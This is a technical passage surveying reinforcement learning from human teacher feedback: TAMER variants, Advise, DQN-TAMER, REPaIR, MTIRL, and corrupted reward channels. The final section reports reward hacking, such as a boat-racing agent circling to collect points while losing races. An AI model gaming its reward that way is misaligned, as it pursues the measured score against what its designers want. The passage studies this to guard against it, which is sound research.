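A larger state space also affects how well the teacher's feedback works. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars. They ran the unaided learner 500 times for 50,000 episodes each and built a simulated teacher from the highest-valued action in each state, rather than labelling every state by hand. The teacher responded to half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. They kept all the settings from the smaller game.

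Action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping now performed about the same as the unaided learner. Advise still learned faster.

The settings explain much of the difference. In the other three methods, each label raises the weight for that state and action by 1, and the weight then falls by 0.001 at every step without another label. A single label therefore loses all its influence after 1,000 steps. If each car keeps to its own lane, the small game has at most 256 states, or 1,280 pairs of state and action. An agent that visited all the pairs equally often would return to each about every 1,280 steps. In the larger game, it would return every 166,800 steps, long after the label had lost its influence. In practice, visits are uneven, so labels in common states still have some effect, but most fade before the agent can use them.

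Advise doesn't have this problem because its labels don't fade. Griffith and colleagues say the other methods would need larger increases and a slower decline, which the designer would have to find by hand. The test therefore shows that the other methods' settings don't carry over to a larger game, though the methods might still work there with better settings.

Advise also needs more labels as the state space grows, because a label in a table applies to only one action in one state. A simulated teacher hides this problem, but a person who gave one label every two seconds would need about 93 hours to label all 166,800 state-action pairs once. The agent doesn't need a label for every pair, since good play avoids many states, but a real teacher's time still becomes a limit long before memory does. The solution is to let one label affect many states.

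### Sharing feedback between similar states

Sridharan's Tetris agent described the board with 21 features. No table could hold the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible boards, but each policy was a list of 21 weights. At eight bytes per weight, a policy takes 168 bytes, and six take about 1 KB. The N + 1 objection does not apply here, because memory depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Sridharan also found that twelve of the features were enough for similar performance.

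Features also spread feedback from one state to others. If a teacher says "wrong" when a move leaves a hole in the stack, the agent corrects its prediction by lowering the weight on the number of holes, which lowers the predicted feedback for every move that leaves a hole, on any board. But a person has to think of that feature first. A neural network can learn its own features from examples, in layers of units between the input and the output. Training it on one label changes the shared weights, which also changes the predictions for other states that activate the same units.

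Mistakes spread in the same way. If a teacher wrongly objects to one move, the agent also becomes less likely to make similar moves that the teacher has never judged. Correct labels on nearby states tend to offset random mistakes. A misunderstanding that covers a whole region isn't offset this way, and the network may extend it beyond that region.

### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined two networks. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values from reward. The other is a feedback model, as in TAMER. Each has a single hidden layer of 100 units. The agent trains them separately and takes the action with the highest value of

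α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × Ĥ(s, a)

This is action biasing with neural networks. Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, so α_h halves about every 6,900 steps.

When a label arrives, the agent attaches it to each of the recent actions it might refer to and immediately trains the feedback model on the resulting examples. It also stores these examples and regularly trains on random samples from the store, so it uses each label many times. The store grows with the number of labels rather than the number of states.

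Arakawa and colleagues tested the agent in an eight-by-eight maze and in Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to a destination. A simulated teacher said "right" when the agent got closer to its target, measured in squares across and down, and "wrong" otherwise. In the tests with delay, the feedback arrived up to two steps late, most often one step late. The agent's model of the teacher was slightly wrong because it assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely.

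The experiments compared DQN-TAMER with a plain DQN, a DQN that added feedback to its reward, and a network trained on feedback alone. Adding feedback to the reward helped when the feedback arrived immediately, but not when it was delayed. The network trained on feedback alone did especially badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving when the teacher left after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER continued to learn from reward after the teacher left and did better than the other three.

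They also drove a small robot car through a physical maze, using a camera to read the teacher's face. A happy expression counted as "right", and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as "wrong". The software misread about 15 per cent of expressions, but the car still learned the maze. The demonstration had no comparison, so it doesn't show how much the faces helped.

The 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* considers DQN-TAMER's gains in the simulations slight. It also doubts that labels based on distance resemble human feedback, which tends to be positive and changes with the agent's behaviour. However, the simulated teacher was imperfect too, because its rule ignores walls and would mark a necessary detour as "wrong" every time.

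The experiments use neural networks but provide little evidence about large state spaces. In these tasks, the network is larger than the table it replaces. A table for the maze would have 64 × 4 = 256 entries, while a network with two coordinates as input, 100 hidden units and four outputs has 704 weights.

### Deep Policy Shaping

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) tested a network on a task where a table would require dividing the states into cells, in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, replaces the label counts in Advise with a network that takes the state as input and estimates, for each action, the probability y that the action is optimal. As in Advise, the agent multiplies the resulting policy by the one it has learned from reward.

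The network also has to allow for a teacher who makes mistakes. If the teacher's consistency is C, the probability of each label is

P("right") = y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)
P("wrong") = y × (1 − C) + (1 − y) × C

Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the labels it received. Suppose C is 0.8 and the network gives an action a 90 per cent chance of being optimal. A "right" label then has a probability of 0.74 and a "wrong" label 0.26. Even if the network were certain the action was optimal, it would give a "wrong" label a probability of 0.2, so one contrary label can't force a drastic correction. At C = 0.5, both labels have a probability of 0.5 whatever the network predicts, so it learns nothing from them.

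Wei and colleagues added two safeguards. The network has several sets of outputs on a shared base, which should give a better estimate of its uncertainty. The agent also limits every y to a range around 0.5 that narrows over time. Once the range is 0.4 to 0.6, for example, the teacher can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 2.25. The feedback policy then has little influence on the agent's choice, even if the network has overfitted its labels.

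The test task was Reacher, in which a simulated two-joint arm has to touch a target. The agent could turn either joint in either direction or stay still, and it earned a point for each step the arm's tip was very close to the target. A trained DQN acted as the teacher, and Wei and colleagues reversed some of its labels at random. Because tuning takes too much of a real teacher's time, they averaged each method's results over 100 randomly chosen settings. The table shows the area under the learning curve, in millions.

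| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than DQN-TAMER (by 11 per cent) and the plain DQN (by 16 per cent). When 75 per cent of the labels were correct, none of the differences were significant. At 60 per cent, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than the plain DQN, which had no teacher. Deep Policy Shaping did slightly worse than the plain DQN, but that difference could be due to chance.

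The comparison favours Deep Policy Shaping somewhat, because it received the true C each time and DQN-TAMER had no setting for the teacher's accuracy. The reversed labels were also random, the kind of error a network handles best. Still, the results suggest that in continuous spaces policy shaping keeps its main advantage, which is that a poor teacher does little harm.

### What several networks cost

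Storing N + 1 networks requires N + 1 sets of parameters, however many states there are. Small control policies need little memory: a robot-arm policy with 675,609 parameters takes 2.7 MB, so six take 16 MB. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes each, so six copies take 84 GB. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that graphics memory grew roughly in proportion to the number of language-model policies loaded at once. The computation for updates stayed almost the same because the policies shared a fixed budget of training attempts.

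Matching also takes computation during play. To compare a teacher with five candidates, the agent has to evaluate six policies in each state, whereas action biasing evaluates two. The agent can instead save some states during play and compare the policies on them later, because the degree of match is an average and can be estimated from a sample. With 400 randomly chosen states, the standard error for a match of 65 per cent is about 2.4 percentage points.

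Scoring the candidates can take much longer. Suppose two candidates differ by 10 per cent in average score, and the standard deviation of a single episode's score is half the average. Each candidate then needs about 200 episodes before the difference is twice its standard error, so five candidates need about 1,000. Running these takes little time in a fast simulator but could take weeks on a robot. Sridharan's cross-entropy learner avoided most of this extra time because it already had to score many policies to learn.

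The teacher's time is probably the scarcest resource. Teaching five candidates separately takes five times as long as the one session that Sridharan's single feedback policy needs. That policy also lets the agent add candidates after the teacher has left. A designer who wants more candidates should therefore first make the teaching independent of them.

### Cheaper sets of policies

Several recent methods store a set of policies as small changes to one network. The most common is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A layer that connects 400 units to 400 others has 160,000 weights. A rank-8 correction to that layer has 8 × (400 + 400) = 6,400 weights, or 4 per cent as many.

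Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) measured the memory savings on a simulated robot arm in *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a base policy to pick up and move a small cylinder, then adapted it to six other tasks, with 100 runs for each task and setting. At rank 8, ten policies took 4.1 MB instead of 27.1 MB, and fifty took 9.5 MB instead of 135.5 MB. Success rates were similar to those of fully retrained networks, though rank 1 was often too small for the harder tasks.

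The adapters saved less computation than memory. They increased the computation for each evaluation by 0.6 to 7.3 per cent, depending on the rank, but reduced the arithmetic for training by 23 to 30 per cent. The simulator took up most of the running time, so Lyngset and colleagues call the actual gain in speed negligible.

Designers of language models use adapters for the same reason. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes a population of policies that share one fixed model, each with its own adapter. According to *Soft Specialists* (2026), the extra memory for such a set grows with the number of policies times the adapter rank, and one batch is enough to evaluate all the policies. But in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025), combining the outputs of ten adapters took four times as much working memory as using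 one.

A shared network with a separate output layer, or head, for each policy needs even less memory and computation. *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports parameter counts for a network that controls 16 kinds of robot. The shared version has 431,648 parameters, and giving each kind of robot its own head adds only 3,870, or 0.9 per cent. An alternative with four expert networks adds 78.4 per cent and must evaluate all four at each step.

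De Paola, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *K-Myriad*, trained up to 50 policies as heads on one network, which calculates all their actions in a single pass. On open ground, a run of a simulated four-legged robot took about 40 minutes with 1, 10 or 50 policies. The policies shared 1,000 attempts per update, so each of the 50 learned from only 20. Together, the 50 policies explored open ground more slowly than a single policy, but they did better on rough terrain. Even with a shared network, De Paola and colleagues had to test each head over several attempts to choose the best one for a new task.

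Q-functions can share weights too, and each one defines a candidate policy if the agent takes its highest-valued action. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) store one shared matrix per layer and two short vectors for each Q-function. Multiplying the two vectors gives a full-sized matrix, which rescales each shared weight. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten Q-functions would need 70,656 weights in this form, compared with 655,360 as separate networks.

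Their system used 0.97 GB of graphics memory and took 17.8 seconds per round of training. An earlier method with separate Q-networks used 1.8 GB and took 103 seconds. The earlier method also sampled and evaluated extra actions, so sharing doesn't account for all of the difference in speed.

### When the policies share too much

The less memory and computation a set uses, the more its members have in common, but matching requires candidates that make different mistakes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as a choice of where the members branch off from a shared network. Branching late saves more parameters but lets the members differ less. Nguyen and colleagues also note that networks with several heads often lack diversity, so they start each member from different random signs.

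Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested five networks that predict the motion of a four-legged robot and share 89 per cent of their parameters. The networks disagreed far too little for the size of their errors. Five fully separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement, but needed 3.5 times as many parameters. Some of the improvement may come from those extra parameters, and Singh tested predictions of motion rather than policies. Still, the result suggests that agreement among networks that share parameters may be weak evidence for an agent to rely on.

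The loss of diversity can be complete. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that three heads trained on a shared network became identical within 1,000 steps, despite a penalty for similar outputs. If five candidate policies became identical in this way, they would be no more useful than one.

Related policies can become different if the designer trains them to. De Paola and colleagues rewarded their policy heads for visiting different states, and the heads specialized. But this training did not use the task's reward function, so many heads might score too poorly to serve as candidates. The policies in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* all started from the same language model, but separate training on different parts of the data made them diverge. One measure of the difference between their responses rose from 0.026 to 0.087 early in training.

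Sharing a network can also make policies worse when they need to behave very differently. In *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a single shared policy performed worse as the number of distinct phases in a task grew, while separate policies did not. Making the shared network wider or deeper did not bring its performance up to that of separate policies.

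A designer can judge how informative a set of candidates is by measuring how often they choose the same action on a sample of states. If two of them agree 98 per cent of the time, deleting one loses almost no evidence about the teacher. Candidates from different learning algorithms are more informative, but they are also the hardest to store as small changes to one network.

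## Learning which feedback to trust from results

Most of the methods above give each teacher a single trust weight, which works badly when the teacher's mistakes depend on the state. A teacher who is always right in half the states and always wrong in the other half has a consistency C of 0.5, so an agent using Advise would ignore every label. If the agent knew in which states the teacher was wrong, it could reverse those labels and learn as much as from a perfect teacher.

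Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) for teachers whose feedback is partly wrong. In one of their examples, a person who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can bend might approve a path the arm can't follow, but give good feedback everywhere else. For each action in each state, REPaIR uses the rewards the agent has collected to keep, discard or reverse the teacher's label before passing it to a learning method such as policy shaping. This requires the reward function to be correct.

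### How REPaIR sets trust

REPaIR suits tasks with sparse rewards, where the reward for a single step reveals little about whether the step was good. The agent therefore uses the total reward for the whole episode. It records every state, action and label, and when the episode ends it goes through the record:

1. It compares the episode's total with the best total it has stored for the same state, action and label, and keeps the higher one.
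2. It rescales this best total to a number x between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest best totals in its whole memory: x = (best total − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
3. It sets the trust t to x if the label was "right" and to 1 − x if the label was "wrong".
4. It keeps the label if t reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if t is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise discards it.

The reasoning is that an action can't be catastrophic if one of the best episodes included it. Using the best total instead of the average also makes sense early in training, when later mistakes ruin many episodes that began well. Those failures would lower the average for good early moves, but they don't affect the best total once one episode succeeds.

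Suppose the stored totals run from −110 to 94, and an action that the teacher praised has a best total of 60. Then x and the trust both equal (60 + 110) / (94 + 110) = 0.83. For policy shaping, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the lower threshold to 0.05 and the upper one to 0.35, so the agent keeps the label. For control sharing, which they call TAMER-P, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85, so the agent discards the label. The agent also discards the label for action biasing (TAMER-W), where the thresholds are 0 and 0.95.

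The thresholds determine how much the teacher can contribute. With those for policy shaping, the learner receives these labels:

| Rescaled best total, x | If the teacher said "right" | If the teacher said "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | right | right |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | right | nothing |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | right | wrong |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | nothing | wrong |
| 0 to 0.05 | wrong | wrong |

The teacher's opinion decides between "right" and "wrong" only in the middle of the range. At either end, the learner gets the same label whatever the teacher said. The thresholds for control sharing and action biasing leave no middle range, so the learner receives the teacher's label only if it agrees with the agent's own results. This limits both the harm a bad teacher can do and the help a good one can give.

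### Harmless mistakes and early failures

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated sorting task. The agent has sixteen objects and must put four in one bin and two in another. At each step it can add an object to either bin, remove one, or end the task. Ending the task correctly earns 100 points, ending it incorrectly loses 10, and every other step loses 1. The fastest solution takes six placements and scores 94. An agent that hasn't ended the task after 100 steps scores −110.

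The best total shows only that the agent can succeed after taking an action, not that the action was a good choice. Suppose the agent puts an object in the correct bin, takes it out again, and then finishes without another mistake. It scores 92, so x for the removal is 0.99. If the teacher correctly called the removal "wrong", the trust in that label is 0.01, and under policy shaping and control sharing the agent reverses the label to "right". The same thing can happen after any successful episode with up to ten wasted steps.

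The formula is also misleading before the first success. Until then, the best possible score is −10, which the agent gets by ending the task immediately. Suppose the stored totals run from −110 to −10 and the teacher correctly labels quitting at the start as "wrong". That label gets a trust of 0, and the agent reverses it under all three pairs of thresholds. Once the agent has scored 94, the trust in the label rises to 0.51, which is enough for policy shaping to keep it. REPaIR therefore has the least information for judging feedback before the first success, when a teacher is most useful.

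### The simulation results

The experimenters varied the share of states in which the teacher was right from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 20. They chose these states at random, and the teacher was wrong in all the others. This is a demanding test, because repeated labels can't correct these errors. Each condition had 30 trials of 100 episodes.

The experimenters fixed the trust parameter (C, p or w) at 0.8 with REPaIR and tried ten values without it. They compared the total reward collected over all 100 episodes. Each cell in the table shows how many of the ten values REPaIR significantly beat, roughly matched and significantly lost to.

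| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR "matched or exceeded" the baselines in 83 per cent of cases for control sharing and action biasing, and in 100 per cent for policy shaping. Each case is one of the six rows and counts as a success if REPaIR beat or matched more than half of the ten settings, so 83 per cent is five rows out of six. Of the 180 individual comparisons, REPaIR won 93, tied 42 and lost 45.

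Most of REPaIR's wins came with teachers who were wrong in most states. In the rows for 60 and 80 per cent, which probably include most real teachers, it won 16 comparisons and lost 20. With a perfect teacher, it lost to half the settings for control sharing and to six of the ten for action biasing. The experimenters explain that an agent with a high trust setting takes full advantage of perfect feedback. The thresholds probably contribute too. Under action biasing, the agent accepts a "wrong" only if the action has never been part of an episode that scored better than about −100, so it throws away most of a perfect teacher's criticism.

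Five of the ten values of C were also easy to beat because they were below 0.5, which makes the agent reverse a perfect teacher's feedback. A designer who expects the teacher to be right more than half the time would never choose them.

The control sharing and action biasing baselines were also at a disadvantage because the teacher's influence barely faded. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reduced it by 0.01 per cent per episode, which leaves 99 per cent after 100 episodes. Knox and Stone had reduced it by 2 per cent per episode, which leaves about 13 per cent. Fading normally protects these methods from a bad teacher, so its near absence probably accounts for part of REPaIR's advantage in the first three rows.

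Comparing REPaIR with Q-learning without a teacher avoids the problem of badly chosen settings. REPaIR beat the unaided learner only when the teacher was right in at least 60 per cent of states, or 80 per cent for control sharing. Unlike the method of Yamagata and colleagues, it therefore gained nothing from a teacher who was always wrong, although Yamagata and colleagues used simulated teachers who were wrong equally often in every state.

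### The robot test

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tried REPaIR with policy shaping on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The gripper moved over a table divided into a four-by-four grid. The robot received 100 points for a successful grasp and lost 10 for a failed one and 1 for each move. It could reliably tell whether a grasp had succeeded, because the gripper closes completely only if there is no cup in it.

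The teacher was an object detector that gave the feedback "right" when the gripper moved closer to the cup's detected location. The arm blocked the camera's view completely in a quarter of the positions and partly in another eighth, so the teacher's errors depended on the state, as REPaIR assumes.

Over 40 episodes, the area under the learning curve averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with policy shaping at C = 0.8, and 1,027 with policy shaping at C = 0.2. Each average came from only five runs, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). The test also didn't include a robot learning without a teacher for comparison, so it shows that a robot can learn with REPaIR, but not that REPaIR or the detector helped.

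### Tuned thresholds and lucky episodes

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that the thresholds depend on the task and the learning method but not on the teacher, so a designer can set them without knowing how good the teacher is. This is an advantage over choosing C, but the designer still has to find two thresholds for each task. For policy shaping, they were 0.05 and 0.35 in the simulation and 0 and 0.95 on the robot. In the example above, a "right" with a trust of 0.83 would be above the upper threshold used in the simulation but below the one used on the robot.

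Luck is a bigger problem, because the stored best total never falls. The simulated task had no randomness, so a high total always showed what an action could lead to. In a task with randomness, an action might ruin 95 per cent of episodes but, by chance, lead to a near-perfect score in the other 5 per cent. After 50 episodes with that action, the probability of at least one near-perfect score is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. After one such score, the agent trusts any praise for the action and reverses or discards criticism of it, however often the action fails.

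A mistake in the reward function would be just as hard to correct. If stalling earned a high total reward, REPaIR might even turn a teacher's objections to stalling into approval.

An agent that can return to the same situation many times can measure a teacher's effect more carefully. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) does this for language models that solve problems in steps. The method replaces one of the model's steps with a teacher's step and estimates how much the outcome improves. One test used 128 samples for each of 30,000 steps. With both teachers tested, the replacement helped more in failed attempts than in successful ones. Averaging over many samples removes most of the random variation, and changing only one step separates its effect from that of the rest of the episode. But this takes millions of samples and a way to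 restart from the same point. Restarting is easy with text or a simulator but usually impossible on a robot.

### Checking advice against the agent's own values

Lin and colleagues checked advice against the agent's Q-values rather than episode totals. A Q-value concerns a single action, so later mistakes in the same episode affect it less. However, it is an estimate that can stay wrong for a long time, whereas an episode total is observed.

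Besides tracking how often its neural network agreed with the adviser, their Minecraft agent measured the network's prediction error, l, against the largest error so far, l_max. The probability of listening on this basis was

1 / [1 − ½ ln(l / l_max)]

This is 1 when the error is at its largest, 0.46 at a tenth of that error, and 0.30 at a hundredth, so the agent keeps listening fairly often even after its predictions have become quite accurate.

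With perfect advice on the harder map, the results varied much less between training sessions. The unaided agent sometimes found a good policy by luck but often ran out of time. With random advice, the agent did about as well as the unaided one. This is useful for safety, but it may not come from the comparison with Q-values, because the benefit of that comparison was unclear. Lin and colleagues suspect that the simulated adviser was harsher than a person would be, because it could repeatedly send the agent into a wall, and a few sessions that timed out lowered the average a lot.

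The agent also moved entirely at random for the first 600 episodes. This gave the network time to learn something before the agent had to compare it with the adviser, but it kept advice from shortening the earliest and least productive part of training.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give a reason to prefer feedback to advice. An agent has to follow advice before it can see the result, but feedback arrives after the action, so the agent can compare it with the outcome before using it in later choices.

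An agent can screen advice before following it by requiring strong evidence from its own estimates. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, the BabyAI study of language-model advice, the agent calculates a lower and an upper bound for the value of each action. Advice passes the check if the suggested action's lower bound is no more than a set tolerance below the highest upper bound of any action. For example, if the suggested action's bounds are 4 and 6, and no other action has an upper bound above 6, the advice passes only if the tolerance is at least 2. A strict check rejects nearly all advice early in training, when the bounds are wide.

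In the BabyAI tests, removing this check made no measurable difference. On one of the two tasks, agents that asked selectively earned slightly higher returns (by about 0.03 points) than agents that never asked. They asked 75 to 82 questions instead of about 3,400. The version whose error margin came from the theory was so cautious that it never asked.

### Checking teachers against one another

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) object in *MTIRL* that checks based on Q-values work badly when rewards are sparse, because the Q-values then contain little information. Their system uses no reward function. It collects several teachers' judgments of whether an action was the best one, combines them into a single "right" or "wrong", and uses that as the agent's reward.

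The system stores favourable evidence α and unfavourable evidence β for each teacher. If it assumes that an unknown teacher is right half the time, the teacher's trust is

(α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

Suppose three teachers have trust values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, each based on eight units of evidence. The first says "right" and the other two say "wrong". If the system multiplies probabilities, as Advise does, "right" gets 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128 and "wrong" gets 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, so the probability of "right" is 0.128 / 0.2 = 0.64. If the system adds the trust values on each side, "right" gets 0.8 out of 2.0, or 0.40.

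Multiplying is more accurate when the trust values are good, but adding is safer when they are still guesses. The system therefore takes a weighted average of the two results. The vote's weight is the mean of 2 / (α + β + 2) across the teachers, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Here it is 0.2, so the combined probability of "right" is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.59, and the agent receives a positive reward. Each teacher then gains evidence equal to the difference between the probabilities of "right" and "wrong", so close decisions change trust only slightly. Here the difference is 0.18, so the first teacher gains 0.18 units of favourable evidence and the others gain 0.18 units of unfavourable evidence.

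In one test, 50 simulated teachers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The combined method was almost always the most accurate, and 487 of 900 comparisons with the other methods were significant. Simple voting was slightly better only when all the teachers were equally good, so there was nothing to gain from telling them apart, and were right less than 75 per cent of the time.

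The second test was a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs, where the agent learned from five teachers. The system stored their answers, and the probability that it asked again about a state and action depended on how doubtful the stored answer was. When the teachers were right 70 per cent of the time on average, the agent came within about 10 per cent of the best solution, while an agent with one teacher came within about 30 per cent. Asking after every action took roughly ten times as many answers and gave worse policies over much of the range, because new mistakes sometimes replaced correct answers. Never asking again was also worse, because one early mistake could trap the agent in a loop.

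Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the teachers do better than chance. Their simulated teachers also erred independently, so the experiments don't test what happens when most teachers share a misunderstanding. In that case, the method would lower its trust in the few teachers who were right, and without a reward function nothing would reveal the mistake. REPaIR, by contrast, can work with a single teacher but needs a correct reward function.

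MTIRL also gives each teacher only one trust value. Hosseini and colleagues tested such a value with a simulated teacher. Their agent could use the teacher's feedback when the teacher always preferred the worse behaviour. When the teacher did so only a quarter or half of the time, the trust value was slightly positive or close to zero, so the agent mostly ignored the teacher. This was reasonable because the reversals were random. If they had depended on the state, the agent would have lost information it could have used.

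Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work. They describe a 2025 method by Pavel Czempin and colleagues that learns how each person's expertise varies with the situation. However, the method assumes that nobody is systematically wrong and needs a set of trusted answers to choose the final model.

### From episode totals to learning curves

Two of REPaIR's designers, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2023), later described a filter called CLEAR (Classification for Learning Erroneous Assessments using Rewards) in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*. CLEAR judges whether feedback is correct from the agent's learning curve, which shows how its reward changes over training, rather than from the best total. In a study with human teachers, CLEAR raised the share of correct feedback from 57.5 to 65 per cent. The filtered agents did at least as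 well as agents without a teacher in every case tested. REPaIR's designers could not show the same for REPaIR when teachers were poor.

An increase of 7.5 percentage points matters when feedback is this unreliable. In Advise, a label from a teacher who is right 57.5 per cent of the time multiplies the odds of an action by 1.35. At 65 per cent, it multiplies them by 1.86, so two labels at the higher rate are worth about four at the lower one. This comparison assumes that the remaining errors are independent, but the errors that get past a filter may well be the persistent ones.

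The original figure for these teachers' accuracy is much lower than the 70 or 80 per cent that designers usually assume, and slightly below the level at which REPaIR began to beat an unaided learner in the sorting task.

Another filter, *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), trains a classifier to detect and remove bad labels, and its agents learned three tasks with up to 40 per cent of the feedback wrong. *RAR^2* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that learn from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model, the judge, uses to grade answers. The judge grades each answer several times on each criterion, and the system drops criteria whose verdicts are unreliable. This improved results on three benchmarks. But repeated grading reveals only inconsistency, so it would miss a mistake that the judge makes every time.

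### Teachers who change

A teacher's reliability can also change over time, and REPaIR has no way to discount old results in its best totals. Asmar and Kochenderfer allow for such changes by assuming that an adviser may switch to another level of reliability at each step. When no suggestions arrive, the agent's estimate of the adviser's reliability gradually returns to complete uncertainty.

Allowing for changes in the adviser's reliability barely affected the score when that reliability stayed constant. In RockSample, a task in which an agent collects rocks of unknown value, the agent scored 21.6 without an adviser and 12.4 if it followed every suggestion from a poor one. It scored 23.6 if it estimated a fixed reliability, and 23.3 if it allowed a 5 per cent chance of a switch at each step. In Tag, allowing for switches made no difference to the score. A designer who expects the teacher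 to tire therefore has little reason to assume a constant reliability, at least if the agent models its task as well as this one did.

People are inconsistent even over short periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two robot operators 100 videos of failed attempts, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take control. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The variation depended on the operator and on the part of the task, so a single trust value would not describe it well, even if each person had their own.

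Zhang and colleagues train a robot without estimating how much to trust the feedback. The robot loses 1 point just before an operator takes control and earns 10 for success. For each action, it learns the whole range of returns that might follow instead of a single Q-value. It then considers several possible actions and picks the one whose worst outcomes have the best average. An action that operators interrupt only some of the time may have a good average return, but the interruptions still appear among its worst outcomes.

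In their tests, the robot's success rate was 22 per cent higher than with an earlier method that treats each intervention as an exact signal. Their approach needs no thresholds for keeping or reversing feedback. However, the robot can't distinguish a justified intervention from one made out of nervousness, so it may learn to avoid good actions that make its operators uneasy.

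## When the reward function may be wrong too

Several of the methods above judge a teacher by reward, so if the reward function is wrong, they lower the agent's trust in the feedback that could correct it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent higher than a winning strategy.

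Suppose a teacher says "wrong" every time the boat circles. Sridharan allowed for errors in both signals, but his best candidate policies would circle too, so the teacher's feedback would rarely agree with them. REPaIR, which needs a correct reward function, would reverse the teacher's objections, and the method of Yamagata and colleagues could do the same once its reward policy favoured circling. Gradually reducing the weight on the teacher's feedback doesn't help either, because the agent ends up following reward alone.

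### What reward alone cannot reveal

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the reward the agent observes. The two can differ because of a bug, a faulty sensor or a badly chosen score. An agent's regret is the difference between the true reward it collects and the most it could have collected if it had known the environment.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each environment with one whose true rewards are reversed. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a state with a true reward of 0.9 in the first environment has a true reward of 0.1 in the second. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves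 the same way in both, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps to divide between two squares, and observes a reward of 1 per step on the left square and 0 on the right. If the observations are correct, staying on the left earns 100 points. If they are reversed, staying on the left earns nothing and staying on the right earns 100. An agent that splits its time equally earns 50 points less than the best choice in either case, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

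As Everitt and colleagues admit, this isn't surprising, because a reward that might be corrupt in any way carries no information. Their next theorem is more worrying because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that most states have a fairly high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent can suffer almost the largest possible regret, whether it maximizes observed reward or treats it only as evidence about the true reward. This can happen with just two corrupt states, if the one that looks best is nearly worthless and the one that looks worst is actually the best.

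Without extra information, an agent can reduce this risk by being less greedy. A quantilizing agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. This works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under the same assumptions, if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the average regret per step is at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, Q-learning's observed reward averaged 0.92 per step, but its true reward averaged 0.01. Quantilizing agents earned a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goals, depending on the threshold, and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one goal. The results varied a lot between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt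 square stays there.

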